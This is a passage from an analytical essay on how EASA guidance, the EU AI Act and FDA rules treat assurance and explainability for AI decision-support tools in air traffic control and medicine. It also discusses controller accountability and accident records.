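The main evidence of performance is what EASA calls learning assurance, which is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the system performs as required on new cases. Developers must show that their data represent the conditions of use, and must keep test data separate from training data. They then test performance, including in adverse conditions, and repeat the tests on the version that will run in operation.

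How strict this evidence must be depends mainly on how critical the function is. An AI that only supplies information can still be safety-critical if people act on it. EASA uses four assurance levels for air traffic management software. In 2024 it said it would initially accept machine learning only at the two least strict levels, and only at the least strict one if the model learns from unlabelled data. If a tool for resolving conflicts belonged in one of the two strictest levels, showing the controller an explanation would not get it approved.

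EASA also calls learning assurance a prerequisite for confidence in the system, and says that explainability is impractical without that confidence. It accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective for assurance and human factors. Other safety measures may then have to deal with the remaining risk.

### From guidance to rules

The concept paper is not binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. They cover Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each area of aviation. EASA intends to amend rules including those on air traffic management and controllers' licences. In Halldale's *Navigating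 the Runway*, EASA explains that the proposal classifies systems by their authority and adjusts the assurance requirements to each system's effect on safety.

This would fill a gap for controllers' displays. In its 2024 paper, EASA noted that under the EU's common requirements for air traffic management, developers did not have to consider human factors when designing equipment. A safety assessment had to consider how a change would affect people, but only in terms of safety.

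In June 2026, EASA also released a draft third issue of its concept paper for comment (EASA, 2026, *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment*). EASA says the draft adds Level 3 and more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that produced MAHALO's optimised advisories.

EASA (2026) described its approach to other aviation authorities in September, in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*. There it lists assurance separately from transparency and explainability, which it describes as the information people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. A list of conditions in which a tool is unreliable would fit this description, even if it revealed nothing about the tool's reasoning. (This was a summary for an international conference, so EASA may not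 have meant to change its definition.)

In the same paper, EASA says that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if the approved aviation organisation using it independently verifies all its output. If the organisation relies on the output for safety without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also requires both explanation and proof of performance. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its risks and, where applicable, any capabilities that help explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and remain aware that they may rely on it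 too much. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. None of these articles requires the system to give a reason for every piece of advice.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision, not the person who uses the AI. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but not how the model works. A patient whom an emergency triage system ranked as less urgent might have this right, but the nurse who used the system would not.

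Article 86 excludes AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, including road traffic, electricity and water. Air traffic is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the article gives neither the controller nor the passengers on aircraft B a right to know why the AI chose a left turn.

The Act has little direct force in civil aviation. Under Article 2(2), only a few of its provisions apply directly to high-risk AI in products that certain existing safety laws cover, including aviation law. Article 108 instead requires the EU to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include Articles 13 to 15 but not Article 86.

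The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The date when the EU adopts the aviation rules matters more for an air traffic control tool.

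### A contrast from medicine

In US medicine, an explanation can sometimes take the place of a regulator's review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover programs that analyse medical images, such as the X-ray reader in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues.

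The FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, sets out how it applies this test. EASA asks for explanations in addition to proof that a system works, whereas a US developer whose software meets all the conditions can avoid proving its performance to the FDA. The US approach makes sense only if clinicians review the basis for the advice, and the experiments give little reason to expect them to do this well.

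For AI that does count as a medical device, the emphasis is closer to EASA's. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint transparency principles, which recommend telling users about a device's purpose, development and performance, and about its logic when that information is available.

### Accountability without better decisions

EASA gives little evidence that explanations improve users' decisions. Its 2024 paper has a note on explainability and trust, which EASA describes as preliminary. The note lists factors that may affect trust, such as the user's experience and the system's reliability, but it cites no studies and concerns trust rather than decisions. The AI Act cites no experiments either, though laws rarely do. Fennedy and colleagues observe that most earlier research on explanations for controllers also assumed that controllers needed them. They interviewed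 controllers because evidence for that assumption was lacking.

Regulators can argue that explanations are justified even if they don't improve decisions, because someone has to account for what happened. Under EASA's scheme, the user remains accountable at Levels 1 and 2. Developers must provide a way to record the system's inputs, outputs and interactions with the user in enough detail to reconstruct the events before an accident. The record may also need to include voice communications or images of the user's actions at the workstation. EASA points out that official safety investigations aim to prevent further accidents, not to establish who was responsible.

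This is a good argument for keeping records that investigators can interpret, but not for showing reasons to the controller while she works.

A better argument for showing her something at the time is that it would be unfair to hold her responsible for a turn she could not assess. But it might be fair if she had a CPA from an independent tool and was free to refuse the turn. Having an explanation available could even leave her worse off if she did not call it up and an investigator asked why.

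Data-protection law is a useful comparison, though it governs decisions about individuals and not the separation of aircraft. According to Cutter's *Explain Yourself*, EU law expects a person who is meaningfully involved in a decision to have the authority and competence to change it, and to consider all the relevant data. Cutter notes that organisations may struggle to show this, because decision tools often save money by reducing the time or skill required. An air traffic controller with ten seconds for each advisory would also struggle to meet this standard, however good the explanation on her screen.
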